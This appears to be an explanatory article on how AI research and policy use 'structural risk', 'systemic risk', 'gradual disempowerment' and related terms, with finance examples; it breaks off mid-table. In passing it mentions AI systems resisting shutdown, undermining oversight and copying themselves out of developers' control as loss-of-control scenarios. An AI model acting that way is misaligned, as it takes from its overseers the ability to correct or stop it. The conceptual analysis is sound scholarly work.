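# Structural risk, systemic risk, gradual disempowerment, structural injustice and sociotechnical harm: what the terms mean in AI research and policy

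## What are the five terms, and when is a dispute only about words?

Some of the harm that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI), or already blame on it, does not trace to a single faulty system or malicious user. Researchers and policymakers have five common terms for such harm: structural risk, systemic risk, gradual disempowerment, structural injustice and sociotechnical harm. The terms come from fields as different as finance and political philosophy, and people in one field do not always notice when people in another use the same term to mean something else.

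One example is loss of control, the scenario in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists loss of control as one of four "systemic risks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, also has a category of "systemic risks", but it puts loss of control under "malfunctions", along with chatbots that invent facts. The EU's drafters and the Report's experts may disagree about how people would lose control of AI, but the different headings are not evidence that they do, because the Report notes in a footnote that EU law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense.

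### The terms and who uses them

Much of the vocabulary comes from two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is concerned mainly with failures, misuse and loss of control of capable AI systems. AI ethics is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the effects of deployed AI on people and groups.

Structural risk is an AI safety term for risk that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, rather than from a single accident or act of misuse. In finance and complex systems science, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down because failures spread or coincide. EU lawmakers and the Report's experts have each given the phrase another meaning. Gradual disempowerment is also an AI safety term. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture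 and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

The other two terms are used more in AI ethics. Structural injustice comes from political philosophy, and Iris Marion Young popularised the phrase in the 2000s, according to the survey article *Structural injustice*. It means a wrong in which social processes put some groups at risk of domination or deprivation, even when most participants act within accepted rules. Sociotechnical harm is harm that a technical system produces together with the social relations in which people build and use it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) builds a taxonomy of these harms from computing research.

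The community names "safety" and "ethics" also need careful handling. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the two camps only to challenge the stereotypes about them. The camps overlap and disagree internally, and many people fit neither. The names are also misleading. Using "safety" only for the risk of human extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Calling only one side "ethics" is odd because the other side's concern for future generations is also a position in moral philosophy.

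In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say they think many safety researchers would accept that their field covers any work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Yet they find that researchers in the field often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to it. They call the concept people think they are using the manifest concept, and the one that guides their decisions the operative concept. The two can differ for any of the five terms, so a paper may define a term one way and use it in another.

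### A risk, a harm, a wrong and a process

The five terms name different kinds of things. Structural risk and systemic risk are possible future losses, sociotechnical harm is a loss that someone has suffered, structural injustice is a wrong, and gradual disempowerment is a process.

Suppose an old dam stands above a town. The possibility that it will burst and ruin houses is a risk. If it does burst, the damage to the houses is a harm. Now suppose that housing rules and low wages have left poor families nowhere to live except directly below the dam. Many people would call that a wrong, and they could do so before any flood. Finally, suppose the residents lose their seats on the board that runs the dam, one every few years. This gradual loss is a process, and it could finish without a flood.

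An engineer who puts the chance of collapse at 1% a year and a tenant who complains that only the poor live in the valley can both be right. The engineer is estimating how likely a loss is and how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act defines "risk" in much the same way, by the probability and severity of harm, according to a recital of the Code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The tenant is making a claim about what people owe one another. On Young's account of structural injustice, the two are partly talking about the same fact, because being under threat of deprivation is itself part of the wrong.

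The distinction helps readers recognize objections that don't address the claim in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues claim that certain mechanisms now keep the economy and the state roughly responsive to what humans want, and that AI could weaken those mechanisms. They say in a footnote that they do not intend to argue whether these systems are ethical or just. A critic might object that the systems were never fair, so there is little to lose. The critic may have a good point about injustice, but it does not yet address the claim about the process. Evidence of rising incomes would not refute that claim either, because they describe a version of disempowerment in which people stay wealthy while their say over the economy shrinks.

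The categories are related. A risk that comes true is a harm, and a process can carry a risk of ending badly, which is why a paper about a process can have "Systemic Existential Risks" in its subtitle. But evidence for one kind of claim is not automatically evidence for another.

### Agency and structure

"Structural" appears in two of the five terms. It comes from a standard contrast in social science between agency, which is what actors choose, and structure, which is the set of positions, rules and incentives that limit their choices. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) apply this contrast by asking whether harm would have been much less likely if one person had behaved differently. If so, it makes sense to look for a careless engineer or a malicious user. They think that in many situations one person's behavior would have made little difference. They compare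 this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their best example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An explanation in terms of agency can stop at the engineers' decision, while a structural explanation also covers whether other engineers in the same jobs and under the same pressure would have done the same.

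The example also shows that the two explanations can both be true. Structure narrowed the engineers' options and discouraged caution, but they still chose to turn off the brake. Someone who stresses the incentives can still hold the engineers responsible.

Researchers also mean different things by "structure". Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean competition, uncertainty and the trade-off between safety and performance. In the stereotype that Bristow and colleagues report, AI ethics researchers focus instead on prejudice and inequalities between groups. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers also have more faith than safety researchers in developers' ability to address the problems. One might expect the opposite, because the ethics side regards the problems as social at root, while the safety side works on technical problems, which look more like a developer's job.

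### Two ways for a vocabulary to fail

People can use the same term, such as "systemic risk", to mean different things. This can create a false disagreement, like the apparent one over loss of control. False agreement is probably worse, because nobody looks for it. Two officials could both promise to reduce systemic risk from AI, and each could cite an official document, while one plans to test models for weapons knowledge and the other plans to track the labour market.

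Different words can also hide a shared meaning. The footnotes of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguish "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI weakens human control through over-reliance. The passive kind seems close to gradual disempowerment. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) puts gradual disempowerment at one end of a range of pathways to loss of control, with an AI system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's hands at the other. Some writers therefore treat gradual disempowerment as a separate danger, while others treat it as a type of loss of control. A researcher who searches for only one of these terms will miss evidence filed under the other and may repeat work that has already been done.

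### Chalmers's elimination test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. Because people often cannot define their own terms, he also offers a way to identify verbal disputes without relying on definitions. This elimination test has three steps.

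1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, over which the parties still disagree in substance, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception discussed below.

Two people can disagree about whether Pluto is a planet while agreeing about its size, its orbit and everything in its neighbourhood. If they can't use the word "planet", it is hard to find anything left for them to argue about, so their dispute looks verbal. A dispute over whether a defendant is a murderer is usually not just verbal, because the two sides still disagree about whether he used the knife even if they can't use the word "murderer".

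The second step needs care because any two people disagree about something. As a working test, Chalmers asks whether settling the leftover question, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original sentence too. He also excludes leftover questions that affect the original dispute only through how the word is used. For example, the two sides might disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Settling that might settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by settling how to use "planet".

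The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", then banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, even though the disagreements were real. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for very basic concepts. But the exception matters for structural injustice, because two people who stop using "unjust", then "wrong", then "ought" may still disagree and have no words left to state the disagreement.

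Chalmers has a shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?", called the subscript gambit. The two sides replace X with X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, one for each side's definition, and see what they still disagree about. "Systemic risk" needs three replacements. Systemic risk (stability sense) is the risk that a whole system breaks down because failures spread or coincide. Systemic risk (EU AI Act sense) is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Systemic risk (deployment sense) is a risk that arises from widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

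Once these senses are separated, the disagreement over loss of control mostly disappears. The EU's drafters count it as a systemic risk in the EU AI Act sense. The Report excludes its active form from systemic risk in the deployment sense, but partly covers scenarios like the passive form under that term. These claims are compatible. A smaller difference remains because the two documents define "loss of control" differently. In the Code, it means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Report limits it to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that resisted shutdown for an afternoon might meet the first definition but not the second. Chalmers's advice in such a case is to ban the term "loss of control" as well and repeat the test.

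One objection is that the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet isn't only about words, because even if both sides agree on every other fact about Pluto, there is still a fact about whether it is a planet, and facts are worth getting right. Chalmers, who credits Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson with this objection, replies that the remaining question is interesting only because of language. One could answer it by finding out how people use "planet", without learning anything new about Pluto. He thinks valuing the extra belief for its own sake would be a kind of fetishism.

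That seems right about Pluto, but it helps less where how a word is used has practical consequences, as Chalmers grants. Courts have to decide what counts as murder, and whether a community counts an act as torture can change what people think of it. Such disputes may be verbal without being *merely* verbal. The difference matters because, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the natural response to a "merely verbal" diagnosis is to declare the dispute over.

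Disputes about AI vocabulary are often about more than words. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert and whose concerns receive political attention. Legal labels have more direct effects. A company that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commits itself to assessing loss of control because the Code lists it as a systemic risk. Companies take on no obligations when the Report uses the word "malfunction".

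## What does "structural risk" mean in AI safety?

The term "structural risk" grew out of dissatisfaction with how researchers who worried about AI in the 2010s usually sorted its dangers, which was into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a voice in a scam. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, dealt with accidents in this sense and argued that researchers could study them without speculating about superintelligent machines.

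Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the list left too much out. People who ask only about misuse and accidents tend to look at the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system failed. They then propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the causal chain is often much longer, with earlier points where governments could have intervened.

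Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one well-known account of the First World War, interlocking train schedules forced European states to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example is only meant to show that a technology can make war more likely even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

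### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" to complement the accident and misuse perspectives. It focuses on how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment affects the way people build and use AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of how AI affects structure is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on hidden submarines. If AI made submarines and mobile launchers much easier to track, a state might fear losing its weapons and escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the scenario illustrative and leave open how plausible it is. They see similar mechanisms in AI that favors big companies,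 makes it cheaper to replace workers, or makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

To show how structure affects AI, they use the Uber crash, in which the car's emergency brake was disabled. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such weapons could cause accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. More caution from Work would not remove the pressure to adopt them, because that pressure comes from the adversaries.

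In the nuclear example, AI helps cause a harm that may not itself involve AI, whereas autonomous weapons do the harm themselves as a result of outside causes. Both examples involve pressure on decision-makers, including competent and well-meaning ones. Within a country, regulation and liability law can change the incentives for everyone at once. No authority can do this between countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend work on shared norms and institutions. They also want more social scientists and historians in AI policy, since many of them study how bad outcomes that nobody wanted come about.

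### A way of looking, or a class of risks?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly wrote about a structural perspective, but near the end of their essay they also used the term "structural risks". Other writers adopted the term. For example, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites their essay for the third.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone (2022) tried to undo this shift. They say structural risk is primarily a perspective that one can take on any risk. It means asking how much of the risk comes from incentives that push people, even competent and well-intentioned people, toward harmful actions. If any risk can have such causes, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much money should go to "structural risk" as opposed to accidents.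 One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures.

In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone allow that someone could define structural risks as the class of risks in which structural causes are especially important. They ask anyone who does so to be explicit about it, and warn that the class would have vague boundaries.

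They do find two groupings useful, one for each direction of influence. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and the spread of language models by researchers who need publications, if other people then use the models for mass misinformation. "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI" include the nuclear case. Both groupings overlap with accidents and misuse; the misinformation example, for instance, involves bad intentions. But some scenarios are neither accidents nor misuse. For example, capable and well-meaning people might hand over control to AI systems step by step because they could not otherwise stay competitive.

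This seems right as advice about reasoning, and it would prevent a good deal of pointless arithmetic. It is less helpful to people who have to write a list of risks, because a perspective that applies to everything cannot be one entry on the list. Clarke later doubted the vocabulary for a different reason, writing in a comment under the post that it mostly adds confusing abstraction. Clarke's simpler main point was that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. If each case were named after whatever it "mostly" came from, Clarke thought it would be unclear what "mostly" meant.

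### Does "structural" mean that nobody is to blame?

David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) attacked the two-part list for a different reason. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thinks "accident" excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects somewhat selfish people to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit, and to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them.

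Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, but that post warns against this kind of statement about proportions. He could instead say that bad incentives are a major cause of most of the ways AI might end humanity. Clarke and Whittlestone would not object to the form of that claim.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words had nearly the opposite connotations for him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. Shah wrote that "structural" sounds more as if the problem lay in the structure and no specific person or organization was in the wrong. If Shah is right, calling a risk "structural", as Krueger preferred, excuses developers at least as much as calling it an "accident" does. Krueger called this a good point and saw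 a rhetorical case for avoiding "structural", but still thought it often described reality better. Krueger worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

But people can respond to incentives and still be to blame, as in the Uber case. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the degrees of culpability found in law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and accident. The Uber engineers seem to fall somewhere in the middle of that scale, where neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits well. By contrast, *What we're missing*, a forum post that argues for more work on structural risks, defines them as bad outcomes of accumulated events for which no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed.

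Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, could not tell how much of the argument was about the connotations of "accident" and how much was about how a catastrophe would happen. He suggested a test very close to Chalmers's elimination test. He asked whether Krueger would still object to what people write if a browser extension replaced "accident" everywhere with "incident that was not specifically intended" by the people who started the AI program. Krueger would, because the new wording still implies that there is one such program, which leaves out many possible disasters.

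So the dispute was about more than wording. Byrnes himself described a disaster that the two-part list handles badly, in which two countries at war each order an AI system to win, both systems obey, and humanity dies in the crossfire. By his own definitions this is neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed that the two-part list was a poor one. But he still thought the line between what designers want and don't want was fairly solid, and he regarded unclear cases as exceptions.

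In the same thread, Scott Emmons asked where the term "structural" came from, since the related literature he knew, from the engineering field of system safety, used "systemic". Another reader referred him to the 2019 essay.

### Google DeepMind's fourth area

Two years later, Shah and Emmons wrote a paper at the AI company Google DeepMind with Allan Dafoe, co-author of the 2019 essay, and others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper describes four areas of risk.

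- Misuse: a user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

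The paper's overview diagram summarizes the last of these as harms "where no single agent is at fault". A later section adds the conditions that no human or AI intends the harm and that its cause lasts long enough for people, in principle, to have plenty of time to counteract it.

Shah and colleagues then set structural risks aside. They want to group dangers that have similar remedies, and they think each structural risk often needs its own approach. AI developers are also badly placed to deal with these risks, because the remedies tend to be new norms or institutions, and people may have to decide through politics what counts as a solution. Shah and colleagues still expect technical work to help indirectly. For example, if developers can train models to follow arbitrary standards, governments can regulate models with even fairly vague standards.

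This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a technical paper, but it makes "structural" partly a label for leftover risks. The paper's examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Another is the possibility that AI systems are conscious, which raises ethical questions but is not obviously a dynamic among several agents.

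The meaning of "structural risk" has changed in several ways since 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that changing one agent's behavior often makes little difference, and Shah and colleagues made this a requirement for counting a risk as structural. They also excluded intended harm, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that outcomes like crisis escalation and privacy erosion could also be caused maliciously. The 2019 essay does not mention fault as a criterion, and fault differs from the power to prevent harm. If ten companies all skip a safety test that they know matters, each may be at fault even though none could have prevented the harm alone.

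The largest change is that nearly all the DeepMind paper's examples of structural risk concern AI's effect on people and society, including its effect on the balance between attack and defense. The paper mostly covers the effect of competition on AI in other places. Shah and colleagues discuss militaries that deploy AI under competitive pressure despite the risks, which is very close to the situation that worried Bob Work, but they do so under "mistakes". They say that the four areas overlap and are not a categorization, so this placement does not contradict the paper. Still, a reader who looked only under "structural risks" would miss half of what the 2019 essay was about.

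The meaning narrowed again in the press. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described structural risks as harm from interacting AI agents when no single system is at fault, which leaves out the role of people and organizations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) covers roughly the same narrower topic but uses the term "systemic".

### Causes, feedback loops and the word "systemic"

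Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised 2025), by contrast, widens the term. It defines structural risks as the "dynamics" that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system. These include incentives, inequalities of power and feedback loops. Under this definition, structural risk is closer to a process than to a possible loss.

Kilian takes two of his categories from Clarke's division and adds a third.

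- Antecedent structural causes come before the AI hazard and make it more likely. His example is a company that releases an unsafe model without thorough testing because of an economic or geopolitical race.
- Antecedent AI system causes start from the technology. They include social media algorithms that alter what people believe, and AI that helps someone design a biological weapon.
- Deleterious feedback loops occur when causes and effects reinforce each other. Companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, governments invest more for reasons of national security, and the extra investment makes the companies hurry more.

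Kilian gives the feedback loops their own category because he thinks they can turn a manageable problem into a persistent or growing one. One of his examples is the contest over computer chips. China removed barriers between its civilian and military research, which increased Western distrust, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Kilian, the restrictions then led to a black market and sped up China's own chip production. He traces such loops to trust, power and incentives.

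In the chip example, each government can cite the other's last move as its reason for acting, which shows what a loop adds. But Kilian's categories cover almost everything. They include AI-designed bioweapons, which most people would classify as misuse, and Kilian himself says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. The evidence is also uneven. For instance, he writes that people widely believe social media contributed to the Brexit result, which is evidence about beliefs more than causes. Much of the paper proposes simulations and scenario exercises that could test the loops, so the loops are best read as hypotheses for now.

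In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (November 2019), Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues had already used "structural" for an approach and "systemic" for the risks it reveals. They drew on Zwetsloot and Dafoe but wrote for AI ethics, where they thought the debate relied too much on technical fixes and on holding particular actors accountable. In their usage, systemic risks come from neither accidents nor malicious use and can't be traced to individual actions.

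Their example is an AI service that forecasts harvests. Suppose it predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. Even if the forecast is correct and meant to help, prices could jump, growers could hoard, and a strong country with failing soil could be tempted to seize its neighbor's land. The service's operators would have to consider who receives the forecast and on what conditions, and improving the model's accuracy would not answer those questions.

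If this usage had spread, the perspective and the risks would have had different names, which would have avoided the confusion that Clarke and Whittlestone complained about. It would also have given "systemic risk" yet another sense. "Structural" has continued to acquire new meanings too. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) defines "structural harms" in terms of entrenched bias that disadvantages certain groups. In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026), a "structural risk" is a typical drawback of the outlook that dominates an institution, such as surveillance where the state's outlook dominates.

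### One case: a race that shortens testing

Suppose company A plans six months of safety tests for a new model. Its competitor B announces that it will release a model in two months, so A cuts its tests to two months. A's model has a flaw that testers would probably have found in the fourth month. A utility uses the model to run a power grid. The model has no information that one of the lines is weak, so it overloads the line and blacks out a city.

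| Version | What the blackout is |
|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | An accident on its face, with competition among its causes |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | An AI risk with structural causes, and partly an accident |
| Krueger | Structural, and not an accident, if A knew that shorter tests were dangerous |
| Shah and colleagues | A mistake, and perhaps also a structural risk |
| Kilian | The result of an antecedent structural cause, and part of a feedback loop if B now cuts its tests further |
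| Schim van der Loeff and colleagues | A failure for which A may be accountable, within a race that is itself a systemic risk |

Most of these answers are compatible, because none of them requires disputing a fact about the blackout. The DeepMind answer is harder to work out. If A had kept to its six months, this blackout would not have happened, so changing one company's behavior would have prevented the harm, and by that reasoning it was not structural. But the utility might then have bought B's model, which had also been tested for only two months and could have had the same flaw. A's caution would then have changed only whose model failed. Whether the harm counts as structural therefore depends on whether the question is about this particular blackout or about blackouts of this type, and the definition does not specify which.

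The versions also differ if there is no race. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three past technological disasters that AI companies may drift toward failure through the way organizations work, without negligence or malice. "Normalization of deviance" is a sociologists' term for people getting used to departures from a standard because nothing has gone wrong so far. On this view, A could complete every planned test and still release the flawed model because its staff had got used to warning signs. Shah and colleagues name culture as well as incentives among the drivers of structural risk, so their version could include this case. Clarke and Whittlestone define structural causes as incentives, so habit alone would not clearly qualify.

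The label affects which remedy people choose. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend standard safety engineering, including thorough testing and careful, staged deployment. That is good advice, but A already knew how to test its model and had planned to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would look for a rule that also binds B, so that A could finish its tests without losing its customers.

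## What does "systemic risk" mean in finance and complex systems science?

The blackout in the last example hit one city. Someone who studies systemic risk would ask how much larger it could get. The failed line might shift its load onto neighboring grids and black them out too. Or a dozen other utilities might use the same model and make the same mistake on the same hot day. Either way, a whole system could break down. Economists have long studied both patterns in banks.

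### Three definitions from finance

In *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Systemic risk is evident when most of the parts move together, for example when many banks fail at about the same time. The failure of one bank is not systemic in this sense, even if its owners lose a lot of money.

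The law professor Steven Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, describes a shock that sets off a chain of failures, or of large losses, among financial institutions or markets. This makes capital more expensive or harder to get, so ordinary companies suffer as well. A better-known phrase about "successive losses along a chain" comes from a 1996 article by Kaufman, which Schwarcz quoted. The phrase is often linked to Schwarcz, for example by Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*.

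Under EU law, a risk is systemic only if it could cause serious harm outside finance. EU lawmakers created the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis to oversee the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), reworded in 2019, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy (the part that produces goods and services) and the EU's internal market. The disruption doesn't have to be a breakdown of the financial system.

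Suppose every hedge fund of a certain type collapses in the same week, but companies keep borrowing at the same rates. Kaufman and Scott's definition covers the collapse if those funds count as a system. Schwarcz's definition does not, because capital has not become more expensive, and neither does the EU's.

In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the economist John Taylor found the term as vague as it had been when Kaufman and Scott wrote six years earlier, and doubted that officials could use it to decide in advance which firms were dangerous. The governor of the French central bank, by contrast, called systemic risk the risk that regulation had failed to capture. Renn, Lucas and colleagues report both views in *Things are different today* (2017) and think the two men differed over what regulators may legitimately do, such as rescue a large bank. A definition can make a rescue look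 justified, so the dispute has practical consequences.

### Contagion and common exposure

A breakdown can spread by contagion, in which one institution's failure causes losses at the institutions that lent to it. It can also come from common exposure, in which many institutions are vulnerable to the same shock.

An example with four imaginary banks illustrates contagion. A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, so it is the most the bank can lose and still repay everyone. The figures are in millions.

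| Bank | Capital | Loans to the other banks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None |
| B | 10 | 12 to A |
| C | 10 | 3 to A, 9 to B |
| D | 10 | 4 to B, 8 to C |

According to Kaufman and Scott, a bank passes a loss on only if the loss is greater than its capital. In this simplified example, lenders to a failed bank get nothing back. Bank A loses 6 on loans to property developers but has only 5 in capital, so it defaults.

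1. B loses the 12 it lent to A. That is more than its capital of 10, so B fails. C loses 3 and has 7 left.
2. B's default costs C another 9. C has only 7, so it fails too. D loses 4 and has 6 left.
3. C's default costs D another 8, and D fails.

A loss of 6 at one bank has brought down all four, including D, which never lent A anything. C could have survived either of its losses alone.

If B had lent A only 8, with the other loans unchanged, B would survive A's default with capital of 2, and C would lose 3 and survive with 7. B could still repay C and D, so only A would fail, instead of all four banks. The outcome changes abruptly once B's loan to A exceeds B's capital of 10. With a loan of 10, B has no capital left but can still pay its debts, while a loan of 11 causes all four banks to fail.

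Common exposure can make banks fail together even if they have not lent to each other. Suppose each of the four banks has instead lent 12 to developers in the same town. If the developers go bankrupt, all four banks fail on the same day. Limits on lending between banks would not have prevented this, but lending to different kinds of borrowers might have.

Panic can increase the damage from a common exposure. When one bank fails, depositors and investors look for others with similar investments. Checking takes time, so they often withdraw their money first, and sound banks can then run short of cash too. Kaufman and Scott compare this to people who see one domino fall and inspect the dominoes nearby.

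Based on the historical evidence, they think common shocks are the more frequent of the two. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected them all. But congressional staff calculated that even if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, only 27 banks would have lost more than their capital. At a loss of 10 cents, none would have. So the four-bank example is harsh in assuming that lenders recover nothing. If A's lenders got back even a fifth of their money, B would survive and the chain of failures would not start.

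That evidence is reassuring about direct loans between American banks, but less so about finance in general. Historians disagree about why banks failed in the Great Depression. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes a third to a half of the failures to contagion and related cash shortages, and another that attributes the failures to the banks' own weaknesses. Losses can also spread through falling prices, which calculations that count only unpaid loans miss. In 1998 the US Federal Reserve feared that if the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management defaulted, the firms that had traded with it would all sell assets at once. Prices would then fall, and investors who had never dealt with the fund would lose money. The Federal Reserve arranged a settlement before the fund defaulted, so nobody knows whether this would have happened.

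Schwarcz also explains why banks do not protect the system themselves. He compares the problem to a shared pasture that each farmer has reason to overgraze. In the example, B earns the interest on its large loan to A, while D bears part of the cost if the loan goes wrong. Clarke and Whittlestone would recognize this as a structural cause. But their term "structural" describes why people take a risk, while "systemic" here describes what could break, so a risk can be one without the other. A single reckless trader could cause a systemic collapse, and bad incentives could cause a car crash that kills one pedestrian.

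### Beyond banks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applied the term outside finance. Its *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) defines a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. The study covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, and deliberately excludes financial systemic risk. It warns that closer connections give harm more ways to spread, and that concentrating people and businesses in one place makes larger disasters possible.

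Renn and colleagues find this definition too loose because it does not specify how large an effect must be or how much society must depend on a system. They think Kaufman and Scott's definition is also too broad. A bank and a living body are both systems, so a single bankruptcy or death would count as the breakdown of an entire system. Renn and colleagues prefer to start from clear examples, such as the financial crisis and climate change, and list what they have in common. The risks are global, their causes are highly interconnected, their effects are out of proportion to their causes, and chance partly determines which of several possible futures occurs.

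Some terms from complexity research help explain how such systems fail.

- **Tight coupling** means that one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems which are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to accidents.
- **A threshold**, or tipping point, is a level at which a small further change has a very large effect, like the step from 10 to 11 in B's loan to A.
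- **Feedback** of the kind Kilian describes can deepen a crisis. In the hedge fund case, falling prices would have frightened investors into selling, and their sales would have pushed prices down further.
- **Ripple effects** reach systems far from the source. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, gives the example of international aviation, which helps countries respond to disasters but also helped spread COVID-19.

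Renn and colleagues illustrate the combination with a simulation of politics in Thailand. Each simulated person supports either democracy or military rule, and their chance of switching depends on what others think. Little changes for long periods, but near a threshold, small chance events can decide whether there is a coup.

A sudden change of regime is not always bad. Renn and colleagues allow for this by making systemic risk depend partly on values. In their definition, people face a systemic risk when a system is at a turning point and they consider some of its possible futures catastrophic. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the risk is systemic. Kaufman and Scott's definition does not depend on values, so it covers the breakdown of a dictatorship as well as that of a banking system.

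The wider meaning also changes what officials should do. If nobody can predict what will happen after a system crosses a threshold, planning for one expected disaster is not enough. Hacker and colleagues report that the International Risk Governance Council's guidelines recommend adapting in repeated steps and preparing for shocks.

### How AI could make finance less stable

The most detailed application of the stability sense to AI is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), from the European Systemic Risk Board's Advisory Scientific Committee. It starts with five familiar sources of financial instability. Two are common exposure and interconnectedness, as in the bank example. The others are liquidity mismatch, which arises because depositors can demand their money today while the bank has lent it out for years; a lack of substitutes for critical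 services; and leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. The paper then examines how eleven existing features of AI could make these problems worse.

| Feature of AI | How it could feed instability |
|---|---|
| Monitoring challenges | Users and supervisors overlook connections and dependencies until a crisis |
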